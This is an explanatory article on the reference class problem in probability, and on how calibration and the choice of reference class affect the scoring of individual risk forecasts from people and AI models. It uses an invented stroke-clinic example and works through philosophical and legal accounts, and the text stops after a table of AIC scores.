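# The reference class problem in scoring AI probability judgments about individuals

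## How one person can have several calibrated probabilities

The reference class problem arises because people usually estimate the probability of a single case from how often the outcome occurred among similar cases, and every case is similar to others in many ways. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives the example of a forecaster who must state the probability that Alice will die within the next 12 months. The forecaster picks a group that includes Alice and reports the proportion of its members who died within a year. But Alice belongs to many groups, and their death rates differ. The group whose observed frequency a forecaster uses to give or check a probability is the *reference class*, and the *base rate* is the share of that class in which the outcome occurs.

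Insurers, doctors and courts have long faced this problem, and AI systems raise it again because they routinely assign probabilities to individual cases. A clinical model may put one patient's risk of a stroke at 15%, and a language model may put the chance of a serious failure in one software deployment at 1%. Both are *forecasts*, stated probabilities for one outcome, whether from a person, a statistical model or a language model. The patient then has a stroke or doesn't, so judging the 15% requires comparing it with what happened in a group of cases, and someone has to choose that group.

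The English logician John Venn first stated the difficulty in 1866 in the *Logic of Chance*, observing that an individual "has not one distinct and appropriate series" to which alone it belongs. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "reference class" in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*. He treated every probability as a relation between two classes, so a probability given without its reference class is an abbreviation.

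### Four forecasters and one patient

An invented clinic has 1,000 patients in four groups of 250. The percentages are the shares of patients who later have some outcome, such as a stroke within ten years.

| | Non-smokers | Smokers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Over 60 | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| All ages | 15% | 25% | 20% |

Four forecasters know these rates, and each uses one grouping for all patients. The population forecaster gives every patient the same probability. The age forecaster uses only age, the smoking forecaster only smoking, and the two-factor forecaster both. For one patient, a smoker under 60, the population forecaster gives 20%, the age forecaster 10%, the smoking forecaster 25% and the two-factor forecaster 15%.

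Several different probabilities for the same person can all be calibrated. *Calibration* means agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies in a stated set of cases. To check it, an evaluator usually collects everyone who received the same probability and counts how many had the outcome.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Patients who receive it | Patients who have the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
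| Population | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Age | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| Age | 30% | 500 | 150 |
| Smoking | 15% | 500 | 75 |
| Smoking | 25% | 500 | 125 |
| Two-factor | 5% | 250 | 12.5 |
| Two-factor | 15% | 250 | 37.5 |
| Two-factor | 25% | 250 | 62.5 |
| Two-factor | 35% | 250 | 87.5 |

(The half-patients come from applying round percentages to groups of 250, and would disappear in a clinic of 2,000 with the same rates.) The observed rate in every row equals the forecast, so all four forecasters are perfectly calibrated, even though they give the same person four different probabilities.

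Forecasts that assign each person the outcome rate of their group are calibrated by construction, whatever criterion divides the population into groups, even the first letter of the surname. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives a weather example in which one calibrated predictor puts the chance of rain at 60% and another at 30%. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because they average over different sets of days.

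Two forecasters can also give the same probability to different people. The smoking forecaster gives 15% to the 500 non-smokers, while the two-factor forecaster gives 15% to the 250 smokers under 60. A doctor who finds "15%" on a chart cannot tell from the number alone which of these groups the patient is in.

The choice affects treatment. Suppose the clinic offers a preventive drug to anyone with a forecast of 20% or more. The smoker under 60 is offered the drug if the clinic uses the population forecaster or the smoking forecaster, but not if it uses either of the other two. With the population forecaster, the clinic treats all 1,000 patients. With the smoking forecaster, it treats 500 people, of whom 125 would otherwise have had the outcome. With the age forecaster or the two-factor forecaster, it treats the 500 patients over 60, of whom 150 would otherwise have had the outcome.

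This also happens with real patients. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2014) thinks the number came from a genetic testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Different doctors may sort the same patient into different categories, as Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*.

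### What each forecaster knows

The four forecasters differ in their *information base*, the set of facts about each case that a forecaster is allowed to use. The population forecaster uses no facts, the age and smoking forecasters use one each, and the two-factor forecaster uses two. For Dawid, a risk figure is always relative to an information base, and changing the base changes which figures are valid.

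Dawid also sets a stricter criterion, under which a forecaster's average forecast must match the outcome rate in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. A forecaster who knows who smokes but says 20% for everybody passes the ordinary check and fails Dawid's, because 25% of the smokers have the outcome. If smoking status is the only information, the forecaster must say 25% for smokers and 15% for non-smokers to pass. Dawid's criterion therefore removes much of the freedom to choose probabilities in this example, but only after somebody has decided what information the forecaster uses.

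Where one information base contains another, the numbers fit together. The two-factor forecaster gives half of the smokers 15% and the other half 35%, which average to the smoking forecaster's 25%. Age and smoking do not contain each other, and here the position is worse. Suppose the clinic had published only the rates by age (10% and 30%) and the rates by smoking (15% and 25%). Write *x*% for the unknown rate among non-smokers under 60. Because the four groups are the same size, the published rates force the other three:

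- smokers under 60: 20 − *x*
- non-smokers over 60: 30 − *x*
- smokers over 60: 30 + *x*

Any value of *x* from 0 to 20 is consistent with everything the clinic published, so the rate among smokers under 60 could be anything from 0% to 20%. Finding the 15% requires counting smokers under 60, because it can't be calculated from the 10% and the 25%.

The two-factor forecaster uses the most facts of the four, but that does not establish 15% as the patient's real risk. A fifth forecaster who also had blood pressure readings might split the same 250 people into two halves, one with a rate of 5% and the other with a rate of 25%, and the patient's probability would change again. Philosophers dispute whether this splitting ends in a true *individual probability*, one that belongs to this particular person, but the example does not require one.

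### Calibrated and still not much use

The population forecaster is as well calibrated as the two-factor forecaster, although the population forecaster cannot distinguish between patients. Dawid gives an extreme example of this. In a place where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one.

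The crystal ball adds *discrimination*, which is how well forecasts rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. Analysts often measure it as the chance that a random patient with the outcome had a higher forecast than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. In the clinic, the population forecaster scores 0.50, the smoking forecaster 0.58, the age forecaster 0.66 and the two-factor forecaster 0.70.

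Good discrimination does not guarantee calibration either. If the two-factor forecaster doubled every number, to 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, the ranking of patients would not change, so discrimination would stay at 0.70, but every forecast would be twice the observed rate. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) argues that if patients with a 70% forecast do not have the outcome about seven times in ten, the forecast is misleading however well the model ranks them. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome coded 0 or 1, depends on both calibration and discrimination.

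### Why one outcome cannot test a forecast

Suppose the smoker under 60 has the stroke. The smoking forecaster, who said 25%, gave the stroke a higher probability than the other three did and might claim to have won. But the stroke was possible under all four forecasts, and a forecaster who had said 90% would have beaten them all. The best forecast of a single outcome is always 100% or 0%, depending on what happened, so judging forecasters on one outcome would reward extreme forecasts and count every honest 15% as a partial failure. The two-factor forecaster gives 250 people a probability of 15% and so expects 37 or 38 strokes among them, even though each stroke looks like a miss when taken alone.

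One outcome does carry a little evidence. A stroke is about 1.7 times as probable under a forecast of 25% as under one of 15%, and no stroke is about 1.1 times as probable under 15% as under 25%. The evidence is much stronger against extreme forecasts. A single stroke refutes a forecast of 0%, and one failure is strong evidence against a forecast of one in a million. But one case is too little evidence to judge the mid-range forecasts that doctors and models mostly produce. Dawid's example is President Obama's remark, after the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, that the odds of finding him there had been 55/45. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't make the 55% any easier to judge.

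The difference between two forecasts shows up only over many cases. Höltgen notes that we should expect about 60 of 100 events to occur if each has a forecast of 0.6, and about 90 if each has a forecast of 0.9. He also bounds how often a sample will mislead. If forecasts run 20 percentage points too high on average across a large population, at most about 10% of random samples of 200 cases will show an average error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 will. For a single case the bound is 99%, so it is almost uninformative.

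Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against many cases, which doctors cannot do for any one patient. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces the record of a Chicago forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour rain forecasts between 1972 and 1976. The forecaster's probabilities matched the frequency of rain so closely that the paper considers the quality of the work beyond doubt, but it adds that nobody can assert anything about the accuracy of the forecast on a particular day. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), which concerns medical AI, makes the same point formally: calibration is a property of the patients who receive the same output, and it guarantees nothing about any one of them.

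More cases solve only part of the problem. Among all 250 smokers under 60, about 37 or 38 will have the outcome, give or take 11 or so for chance. A rate of 25% would have meant 62 or 63, so the smoking forecaster's number is plainly wrong for this group. Among all 500 smokers, though, 125 have the outcome, so the same number is exactly right. The data establish the rate in each group with reasonable precision, but neither the data nor calibration can determine which group the forecaster should use. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that anyone who could already identify the right reference class for each person would look up its rate, and would not need calibration to guarantee what a score means.

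### What an evaluator has to decide

Someone scoring the four forecasters must therefore make some choices before counting anything. The order matters because later choices make little sense until the earlier ones are made.

1. **What counts as the outcome.** The evaluator needs a definition of stroke, a time limit and a source of records. Höltgen notes that even "rain" depends on how much water counts and where somebody measures it.
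2. **What the forecaster is claiming.** If the smoking forecaster's 25% is a statement about smokers in general, it is correct. As a statement about smokers under 60, it is 10 points too high. Settling this means writing down the information base, including any facts the forecaster had and left out.
3. **Which people to compare with.** These might be the clinic's past patients or the *intended-use population*, the people on whom the clinic means to use the forecasts. The two can differ in age, in smoking and in the rates themselves.
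4. **Which groups to check, and how large they must be.** The evaluator should fix these before seeing the results. Anyone free to pick the group afterwards can clear the smoking forecaster by counting all smokers, or fail the same forecaster by counting only those under 60.
5. **How to rank forecasters who pass.** All four pass the ordinary check, so the ranking has to rest on something else, such as discrimination, the Brier score, or the number of strokes the clinic prevents at its 20% threshold.
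6. **What to do about the patient when forecasters who pass still disagree.** The clinic can adopt one forecaster's number, try to repair the disagreement, or tell the patient that the figure runs from 10% to 25% depending on the comparison.
7. **When to check again.** The rates belong to particular patients in particular years, so the evaluator has to say what change in the patients or their treatment would call for a new count.

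## What a probability about a single person refers to

When a doctor tells a smoker under 60 "your risk is 15%", the doctor may be reporting that 15% of the clinic's 250 smokers under 60 had a stroke, which anyone with the records can check. The doctor may instead mean that something in this patient's body tends to produce strokes with a certain strength, or may be saying how strongly to expect one. An evaluator has to know which of these the doctor meant to know what would make the 15% wrong.

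Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, distinguishes two problems. The metaphysical problem is whether the outcome has one true probability, given that the number changes with how we describe the case. The epistemological problem is which number should guide someone who has to act. A doctor who concluded that no true probability exists would still have to decide whether to offer the patient the preventive drug.

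### The problem in every account of probability

Philosophers usually raise the reference class problem against the frequency account, on which a probability is the share of a class in which the outcome occurs. Some frequentists replace the finite class with an endless sequence of cases and take the value at which the frequency settles. This adds a choice of order, because the same cases can give a different value when rearranged. If patients with and without a stroke alternate forever, the frequency of stroke is a half. Reordering the same patients so that two without a stroke follow each one with a stroke changes the frequency to a third, even though no patient is left out. Hájek calls this the reference sequence problem, as *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) recounts.

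Hájek argues that the main rivals to the frequency account have the same problem. The classical account, which suits dice and cards, divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible cases, so the probability depends on how the cases are listed. Dawid points out that two coin tosses give three cases if we count only heads (none, one or two), making the probability of two heads a third, and four if we also count the order, making it a quarter. Nothing in the classical account favours either list.

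On the logical account, a probability is the degree to which some evidence supports a hypothesis. "This patient smokes" and "this patient smokes and is under 60" support the hypothesis of a stroke to different degrees, so the probability depends on the choice of evidence, as it did before on the choice of class. On the propensity account, a probability is the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, as a loaded die tends to land on six. The tendency depends on the conditions that make up the set-up, and somebody has to specify them.

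The subjective account treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, or *credence*, which we can measure by the bets the person would accept. Bruno de Finetti required only that a person's credences be consistent with the rules of probability. That version needs no reference class, but it permits a credence of 99% that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as the person's credence that it won't is 1%. If we add a rule that credences must match observed frequencies, we have to say which frequencies. Hájek concludes that the reference class problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide inference and decisions.

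Hájek answers the metaphysical problem by making conditional probability basic. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. For Hájek, "the probability that John Smith will live to 61" is incomplete until a condition is added, such as "given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50". Reichenbach had already treated probability as a relation between two classes, and Hájek extends the idea beyond frequencies. In the clinic example, 20%, 10%, 25% and 15% answer four different questions, so they do not conflict, and none of them is the patient's one true risk.

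*Reviving Frequentism* argues instead that a physical theory determines which class is correct, although the forecaster may have no way of finding out which one it is. That may work for gases or coin tosses, but nobody has a physical theory of strokes that singles out one class of patients.

Hájek concedes that his proposal does not solve the epistemological problem. The doctor now has four true conditional probabilities that support different decisions about the drug, and has to act on one. Höltgen adds that stating the condition may not determine the probability, because two mortality tables can give different rates for consumptive Englishmen aged 50. The proposal is still useful to evaluators, who can refuse to score a bare "15%" until the forecaster states the condition and the source of the rate.

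### From the group to the person

Doctors and insurers mostly start with a group's frequency and apply it to a member. Dawid asks when this is legitimate. A frequentist would allow it if the cases were repeated trials under identical conditions, like tosses of one coin. A forecaster who thinks of probabilities as credences need only regard the cases as *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on the number of successes and failures, not on their order. De Finetti proved that such a forecaster must expect the frequency to settle at some value and, on learning that value, should adopt it as the probability for each case.

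Dawid uses the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam, to show that exchangeability is easily lost. A forecaster who knows nothing that distinguishes the students can use the failure rate of everyone who takes statistics, while one who knows nothing that distinguishes the exams can use Karl's failure rate across his other subjects. Both figures are defensible, and they will usually differ. If the forecaster learns that Karl is unusually bright, the class's failure rate still describes the class but is no longer a good probability for Karl.

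The rate at which Karl would fail statistics if he sat it over and over may differ from his risk of failing the first time. Dawid argues that each result may affect the next, because failure saps Karl's confidence and success builds it. He compares this to an urn with one red ball and one green ball, from which we repeatedly draw a ball and put it back with another of the same colour. The chance that the first draw is red is a half, but at the start the long-run proportion of red draws is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. So the long-run frequency, even in a sequence that belongs to Karl alone, can depend on later chance events and be a poor guide to his first attempt. Dawid sees a parallel in criminal careers, where committing one offence may make another more likely.

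Suppose Sam's life insurer uses the death rate of past cases that match him on age, sex, smoking and a few other facts. A frequentist would count that rate as Sam's own risk only if those facts covered everything relevant, and someone who works with credences would do so only if the insurer knew nothing else relevant about him. Neither condition is realistic. Dawid accepts that the group's rate is often very useful, but calls it an "individualized risk" to distinguish it from an individual risk.

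### Whether a "deep" risk exists

One way to choose a reference class would be to keep adding facts about Sam until the rate among matching people stopped changing, but Dawid finds no good reason to think that the rate would settle and little empirical evidence that it does. He calls the value it would reach Sam's "deep" risk, the risk given everything there is to know about him.

Gathering such evidence would be hard, because the matching group shrinks with each added fact. If each yes-or-no fact splits the patients evenly, 20 facts divide a million patients into groups of about one. The rates become useless well before then. In a group of 20 people with a true rate of 15%, we would expect three strokes, but none or six would be unsurprising. If the rate changed as the groups shrank, an analyst could not tell whether the added facts mattered or the change was due to chance.

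The rate could also settle in the wrong place. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, the outcome of a coin toss might be perfectly predictable, and its deep probability would be 0 or 1. Dawid suspects that nobody who speaks of a coin's probability has such detailed information in mind. Perhaps the rate would settle at some value in between given a moderate amount of "appropriate" information, but he admits that this is vague, and that even if it worked for coins, that would not justify assuming the same about Sam.

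Medical data also do not settle whether each person has a single true risk. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) starts from the well-documented fact that valid prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks. These differences need not be statistical variation around a true risk, because the paper shows that there is more than one way to distribute risk over the members of a population. The clinic's age and smoking forecasters, for example, distribute the same 200 strokes over the same 1,000 people differently.

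*Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that survival data can identify a group's *hazard*, the rate at which the outcome occurs among people who have not yet had it, but in general cannot identify individual hazards, even after the analyst accounts for the recorded facts about each person. Suppose that 100 people have a constant yearly risk of 10% and another 100 have a constant yearly risk of 30%. In the first year 40 of the 200 have the outcome, a hazard of 20%. In the second year it is 30 of the remaining 160, or about 19%, and in the third year the hazard is 17.5%. The group's hazard falls because the high-risk people drop out faster, although no individual's risk changes. The same figures would result if all 200 people were identical and everyone's risk fell a little each year.

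An evaluator cannot confirm a forecaster's claim to have found a patient's deep risk by counting outcomes. Counts can still refute a model, because its average forecast for a large group must agree with the frequency observed there, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* notes.

### From forecasts to the group

Dawid then starts from individual probabilities, which a forecaster announces for each case in a long sequence, such as rain on each successive day, using a stated information base. Dawid judges these forecasts only by whether they agree with what happened, regardless of where they came from or whether true probabilities exist. He proposes increasingly strict tests of calibration, and the strictest requires forecasts to match the outcome rate in every subset that the forecaster's own information can define.

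A forecaster has reason to accept this test, because anyone whose probabilities are consistent must be certain of passing it in the long run. Such a forecaster gave long-run failure a probability of 0, so failing discredits the forecasts.

Dawid showed that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the sequence goes on. Suppose forecaster A's probability of rain is at least five points higher than forecaster B's on infinitely many days. Both forecasts come from the shared information, so anyone with that information can pick out these days in advance, and both forecasters must be calibrated on them. The frequency of rain on those days would then have to equal both A's average forecast and B's, which is at least five points lower. That is impossible, so there can be only finitely many such days. The same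 argument works for any gap, however small.

This comes closer than anything else in Dawid's survey to deriving individual probabilities from frequencies, but it doesn't determine a probability for the smoker under 60. "Finitely many" can be a very large number of days, and a forecaster could change the probability for any one patient from 15% to 90% without changing any long-run frequency.

The result also doesn't provide a method for making the forecasts. Dawid cites proofs from 1985 that no forecasting system can guarantee calibration for every possible future. For example, if it rained on every day when the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and stayed dry on every other day, no system could be calibrated. Real weather doesn't follow this pattern, but the designers of a system have to assume that it won't.

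The agreement also depends on the information forecasters use. If another forecaster also has data on wind and temperature, the two sets of forecasts can differ forever without either forecaster being at fault. The better-informed forecasts only need to average out to the others, just as any separate rates for smokers under 60 with different blood pressure readings would average out to the group's 15%. Determinism doesn't invalidate the 15% either, because even if some complete record would turn every forecast into 0 or 1, the clinic doesn't have that record. Dawid also worries that putting the same cases in a different order may lead to different requirements.

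Dawid himself would estimate the risk that a prisoner named Cain will commit a violent act on parole by considering everything he knew about Cain and others and naming the odds at which he would bet. Other people have reason to listen to him if his past forecasts agreed with what happened. The only test he rejects is how close his forecast came to Cain's objective risk, because "there are no such things". He also sees a case for using fewer facts. A forecaster who knows a great deal about Cain can in principle make a sharper forecast but will find it harder to be calibrated, so a court might sensibly prefer a short list of characteristics, perhaps one set by statute.

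### Fuller and Devanesan on a patient's risk

A similar dispute arises in medicine. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a Mayo Clinic decision aid that shows 100 people as faces. Without treatment, three of them will have a heart attack within ten years, and with a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, two will. Doctors infer from this that "your risk is 3%, and the statin lowers it to 2%". Fuller thinks this treats the risk as a propensity of the patient, since a pill that lowers the risk is supposed to change something in the patient, whatever the doctor believes.

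He objects to this reading on several grounds. Heart attacks result from mechanisms such as a fatty plaque rupturing in an artery, and nobody has shown that these mechanisms are chancy. Even if they are, the group's average may be a poor estimate for most members. Rates of heart attack or stroke range from under 1% to over 50% across common groups of patients, and if the outcomes are fully determined, every individual risk is 0 or 100%. The studies also don't measure propensities. We can learn that a 100-sided die has a 3% chance of landing on a marked face by inspecting the die. For a patient, we count how other people fared, which is like drawing a ball from an urn and knowing only the mix of colours inside.

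Fuller therefore reads the 3% as a rational credence, the degree of belief that a doctor ought to have if the frequency is the only evidence. Treated and untreated people have separate urns, and comparing the two credences, 2% and 3%, helps the patient decide whether to take the statin. This reading also avoids a mistake that is easy to make with the decision aid, which is to conclude from a net reduction of one heart attack per 100 people that the statin saved exactly one person. It might have prevented three heart attacks and caused two.

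Which interpretation we choose affects what counts as an error. Suppose again that half of the smokers under 60 have a 5% rate and the other half have a 25% rate. If 15% is a claim about each person's propensity, it could be wrong for all 250 of them, and counting outcomes across the whole group would not reveal the error. But 15% is correct as a credence for a doctor who has no blood pressure readings, and the clinic's records can confirm it.

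Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has moved the problem without solving it. A doctor who knows only one group's frequency should adopt it as their credence. But the patient from the 3% population may also be diabetic, a smoker or an athlete, and each fact places the patient in another class with another rate. Devanesan thinks the real question is which objective facts should constrain the credence. He gives the example of two drugs whose separate effects are known but which, when taken together, may have effects that add up, cancel out or turn harmful. Without evidence on how the drugs interact, he thinks, no credence would be rational.

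Fuller partly anticipated this. He admits that his credence reflects a fact about the population and leaves out what is particular to the person, and he suggests that doctors with further evidence could start from the 3% and update it. But Devanesan is right on this point. To update on the fact that a patient smokes, a doctor has to know how much more common smoking is among people who go on to have heart attacks than among those who don't, which is the smokers' heart attack rate in another form.

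He goes too far, though, in saying that without the interaction there is nothing rational to believe. If the clinic publishes only its rates by age and by smoking, the rate among smokers under 60 could be anything from 0% to 20%. That rules out the 25% rate for smokers in general. It also nearly settles the treatment decision, since the rate reaches the 20% cut-off only if no non-smoker under 60 has a stroke. The doctor can still decide to withhold the drug, even though the published rates don't determine a single credence.

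Devanesan proposes causal modelling as a remedy. He holds that credences are meant to track propensities, and that frequencies matter because they help us model what produces the outcome and so work out the propensity in a particular case. A good model of how age and smoking combine would give a figure for smokers under 60 before anyone had counted them. But someone still has to choose which causes to include in the model and estimate their strength from groups of people.

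### Choosing the sets on which a forecast must be right

Höltgen thinks it is a mistake to look for the person's real probability. In his account, every probability is the output of a *prediction method*, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a rule that turns the description into a number. Even in roulette, we give each slot the same probability because we describe the wheel as symmetrical and ignore everything else. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used more information and predicted the results better. On this view, Angelina Jolie was right to call 87% her own risk, provided she understood that the figure depended on a model and was not a property discovered in her.

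Höltgen says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem" because different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so we can choose a method that should be calibrated on the sets we care about. He suggests grouping cases where the same thing is at stake. If forecasts are calibrated within these groups, the total benefit a decision-maker expects will equal the total benefit that follows.

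His claim works well in the clinic. Suppose the drug prevents every stroke, its side effects do each patient one unit of harm, and a stroke does five. Treatment then prevents more harm than it causes when the risk is above 20%, which matches the clinic's cut-off.

| Forecaster | Patients treated | Harm from the drug | Strokes among the untreated | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
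| Smoking | 500 | 500 | 75 | 875 |
| Age | 500 | 500 | 50 | 750 |
| Two-factor | 500 | 500 | 50 | 750 |

Each of the four forecasters exactly predicts the total harm of its own policy. The age and two-factor forecasters do best, and both lead the clinic to treat the same people, so for this decision the clinic does not need to settle whether the smoker under 60 has a risk of 10% or 15%.

Suppose instead that a stroke does more harm to smokers than to other patients. By Höltgen's criterion, the forecasts must now be calibrated among smokers, and the age forecaster predicts 100 strokes in that group, which is 25 too few. The clinic can't determine from its records whether to give a smoker's stroke more weight, because that is a question about values. If the clinic accounts for every difference in patients' stakes, the groups within which forecasts must be calibrated shrink towards single people.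 Höltgen recognises that a series of yes-or-no decisions allows an enormous number of possible policies, and that forecasts good enough to compare them all would have to be perfect, with a 1 for every event that occurs and a 0 for every other.

So the reference class problem remains as a choice of groups, but in a more manageable form. There is no agreed answer to which class a patient really belongs to, but the question of which groups a clinic needs its expected strokes to match the actual ones in can be answered if the clinic says what it wants the forecasts for. People with different purposes will choose different groups. For example, a patient who dreads a stroke and would take the drug at any risk above 12% needs to know whether the figure is 10% or 15%, even though the clinic does not.

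The patient also makes this decision only once. Höltgen says that we should judge policies rather than single actions, but he grants that we can't expect calibration over a few grave decisions, such as the choice of a treatment for breast cancer. He argues that a method's good record still gives some weak reason to trust its next forecast, though caution may be wiser than maximising the expected benefit. That reason depends on past cases being like an unbiased sample of future cases, and the clinic's past patients are not a random sample of next year's.

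## Choosing the population that supplies the base rate

The clinic in the example has enough patients to know the stroke rate in each of its four groups, but forecasters rarely have that much data. Usually few people closely resemble any one patient, so chance can push their observed rate far from the true one. A broader class has more cases, but many of its members differ from the patient in ways that affect the outcome. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have proposed rules for choosing between narrow and broad classes, while actuaries have a formula that uses both.

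### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For the smoker under 60, this means using the 250 smokers under 60 rather than all 500 smokers. If the clinic started recording blood pressure, the rule would mean using an even narrower class, as long as it had enough patients.

Salmon (1971) objected in *Statistical Explanation* that the two requirements conflict. Narrowing a class makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases, and Reichenbach didn't specify how much reliability to give up for more relevance. Franklin (2010) points out in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* that statisticians can at least measure the loss of reliability, because the typical error in an observed rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. But this measurement doesn't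 determine how much error a forecaster should accept. Salmon reports that Reichenbach knew his rule was ambiguous and thought practical considerations often decided the choice.

If narrowness is the only criterion for choosing a reference class, the class shrinks to the individual alone. A US court came close to this when it sentenced Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at New York's JFK airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. Shonubi had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and the sentence depended on the total for all eight. The trial court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which made Shonubi's one known load the entire reference class. After an appeal court rejected that sentence for lack of "specific evidence", analysts used the loads of 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. Franklin asks why the court should use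 that class and not, say, toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, since Shonubi also worked as one.

### The broadest class that no relevant fact can split

Toll collecting is a poor basis for the estimate because it presumably has nothing to do with how much heroin a smuggler carries. Salmon's rule, which builds on this idea, is to use the broadest homogeneous class to which the case belongs. A class is *homogeneous* if no statistically relevant fact can split it, not counting facts that already contain the outcome, such as "will have a stroke". A fact is *statistically relevant* to an outcome within a class if the outcome's rate among members with that fact differs from the rate in the whole class.

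His example is estimating John Smith's chance of surviving another ten years. Smith's age, health and work as a steeplejack all change the survival rate, so the class should take them into account. Splitting the class by eye colour or car licence number, which do not change the rate, would discard useful cases, so the rule does not narrow the class to Smith alone.

Salmon's examples of truly homogeneous classes come from physics. For instance, he thought nothing about a radioactive atom predicts when it will decay. Elsewhere he accepted weaker conditions. A class is "epistemically" homogeneous if we suspect that it could be split but don't know how, and "practically" homogeneous if we know how to split it but doing so is too much trouble. The 250 smokers under 60 are epistemically homogeneous until someone discovers that blood pressure matters. In practice, then, the rule depends on what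 the forecaster knows, much like Dawid's information base.

Testing whether a class is homogeneous also takes data, because in small groups a forecaster can't tell whether a fact is relevant or only appears so by chance. Shalizi restates Salmon's idea by putting two sets of recorded facts in the same cell if they give the same probability of the outcome. To form the cells, a forecaster must therefore already know the probabilities that the cells are supposed to supply.

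Salmon also found a case in which the rule gives two answers. Suppose that draws from an urn are not random. A quarter of the prime-numbered draws (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) are red, and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are red. Each of these sequences may be perfectly homogeneous. Only the second draw belongs to both, because 2 is the only even prime. Salmon accepted that the probability of red on that draw is ambiguous.

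### Alfred, the Canadian former boy scout

The conflict in Salmon's artificial urn example also arises in the gatecrasher case, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. In a later version by Bolinger, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The rate of non-payment is 99% in the crowd, 10% among the former scouts and 33% among the Canadians. Both groups are narrower than the crowd, but neither contains the other.

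In this case, the counts show that Alfred paid. If he had not, the nine scouts and two Canadians who did pay would be 11 different people, but only ten people paid. It's worth checking for constraints like this before choosing a class. If 20 people had paid, the counts would fit either answer, and the conflict between the classes would remain.

Nothing justifies a compromise between the 10% probability of non-payment for scouts and the 33% for Canadians. Suppose that being a scout and being Canadian are unrelated, both among the people who paid and among those who didn't. The odds of non-payment are 1 to 9 for scouts, 1 to 2 for Canadians and, with 20 payers, 49 to 1 for the crowd. Multiplying the odds for scouts and Canadians and dividing by the odds for the crowd gives 1 to 882, or a probability of about 0.1%. This is below both 10% and 33% because each fact is separate evidence that Alfred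 paid, in a crowd where hardly anyone did.

In the clinic, the same calculation gives smokers under 60 a risk of 13%, close to the 15% that the clinic finds by counting. But the assumption can be badly wrong. If Canadian scouts tended to climb the fence together, Alfred's probability of not having paid could be near 100%, and no one could tell this from the rates for scouts and for Canadians.

Larger classes don't remove the conflict. Franklin repeats an old example in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and asks whether Jones, a Texan philosopher, is one. The calculation used for Alfred gives Jones a 95% chance if 5% of all people are millionaires, and 50% if half of them are. Franklin calls the problem unsolved and thinks any way of combining conflicting rates is unreliable. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and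 informative conclusion is often possible even without data on the overlap between the classes. The clinic's 13% gives that view some support, but only for facts that combine in a simple way, which we can't check without data on the overlap.

### Choosing a class as choosing a model

Lawyers have an incentive to pick whichever class helps their client. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a spill of a known carcinogen. Most US courts let such a case reach a jury if studies show that exposure at least doubled the risk, so the case can depend on the estimate of her risk without the spill. The plaintiff proposes women under 50 with no family history of cancer, and the defendant stresses that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. Suppose 4 in 1,000 exposed women like her get the cancer. If the background risk is 1.5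 in 1,000, the spill more than doubled it, but if the background risk is 3 in 1,000, the spill raised it by only a third.

Jurors can reject an absurd reference class by intuition, but no lawyer would propose one. Cheng suggests that courts treat each class as a statistical model and compare classes using the methods statisticians use to compare models. A very narrow class fits the existing data closely, including its chance variation, and predicts new cases badly, like a curve that wiggles through every data point. A very broad class misses real patterns, like a straight line drawn through points that clearly bend.

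One such method is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. It equals twice the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, minus twice the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the observed outcomes. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores of the clinic's four forecasters for the actual 1,000 patients and for a hypothetical clinic of 100 patients with the same rates.

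| Forecaster | Rates to estimate | AIC, 1,000 patients | AIC, 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 1,002.8 | 102.1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 989.0 | 102.5 |
| Age | 2 | 939.9 | 97.6 |
| Two-factor | 4 | 923.5 | 99.6 |

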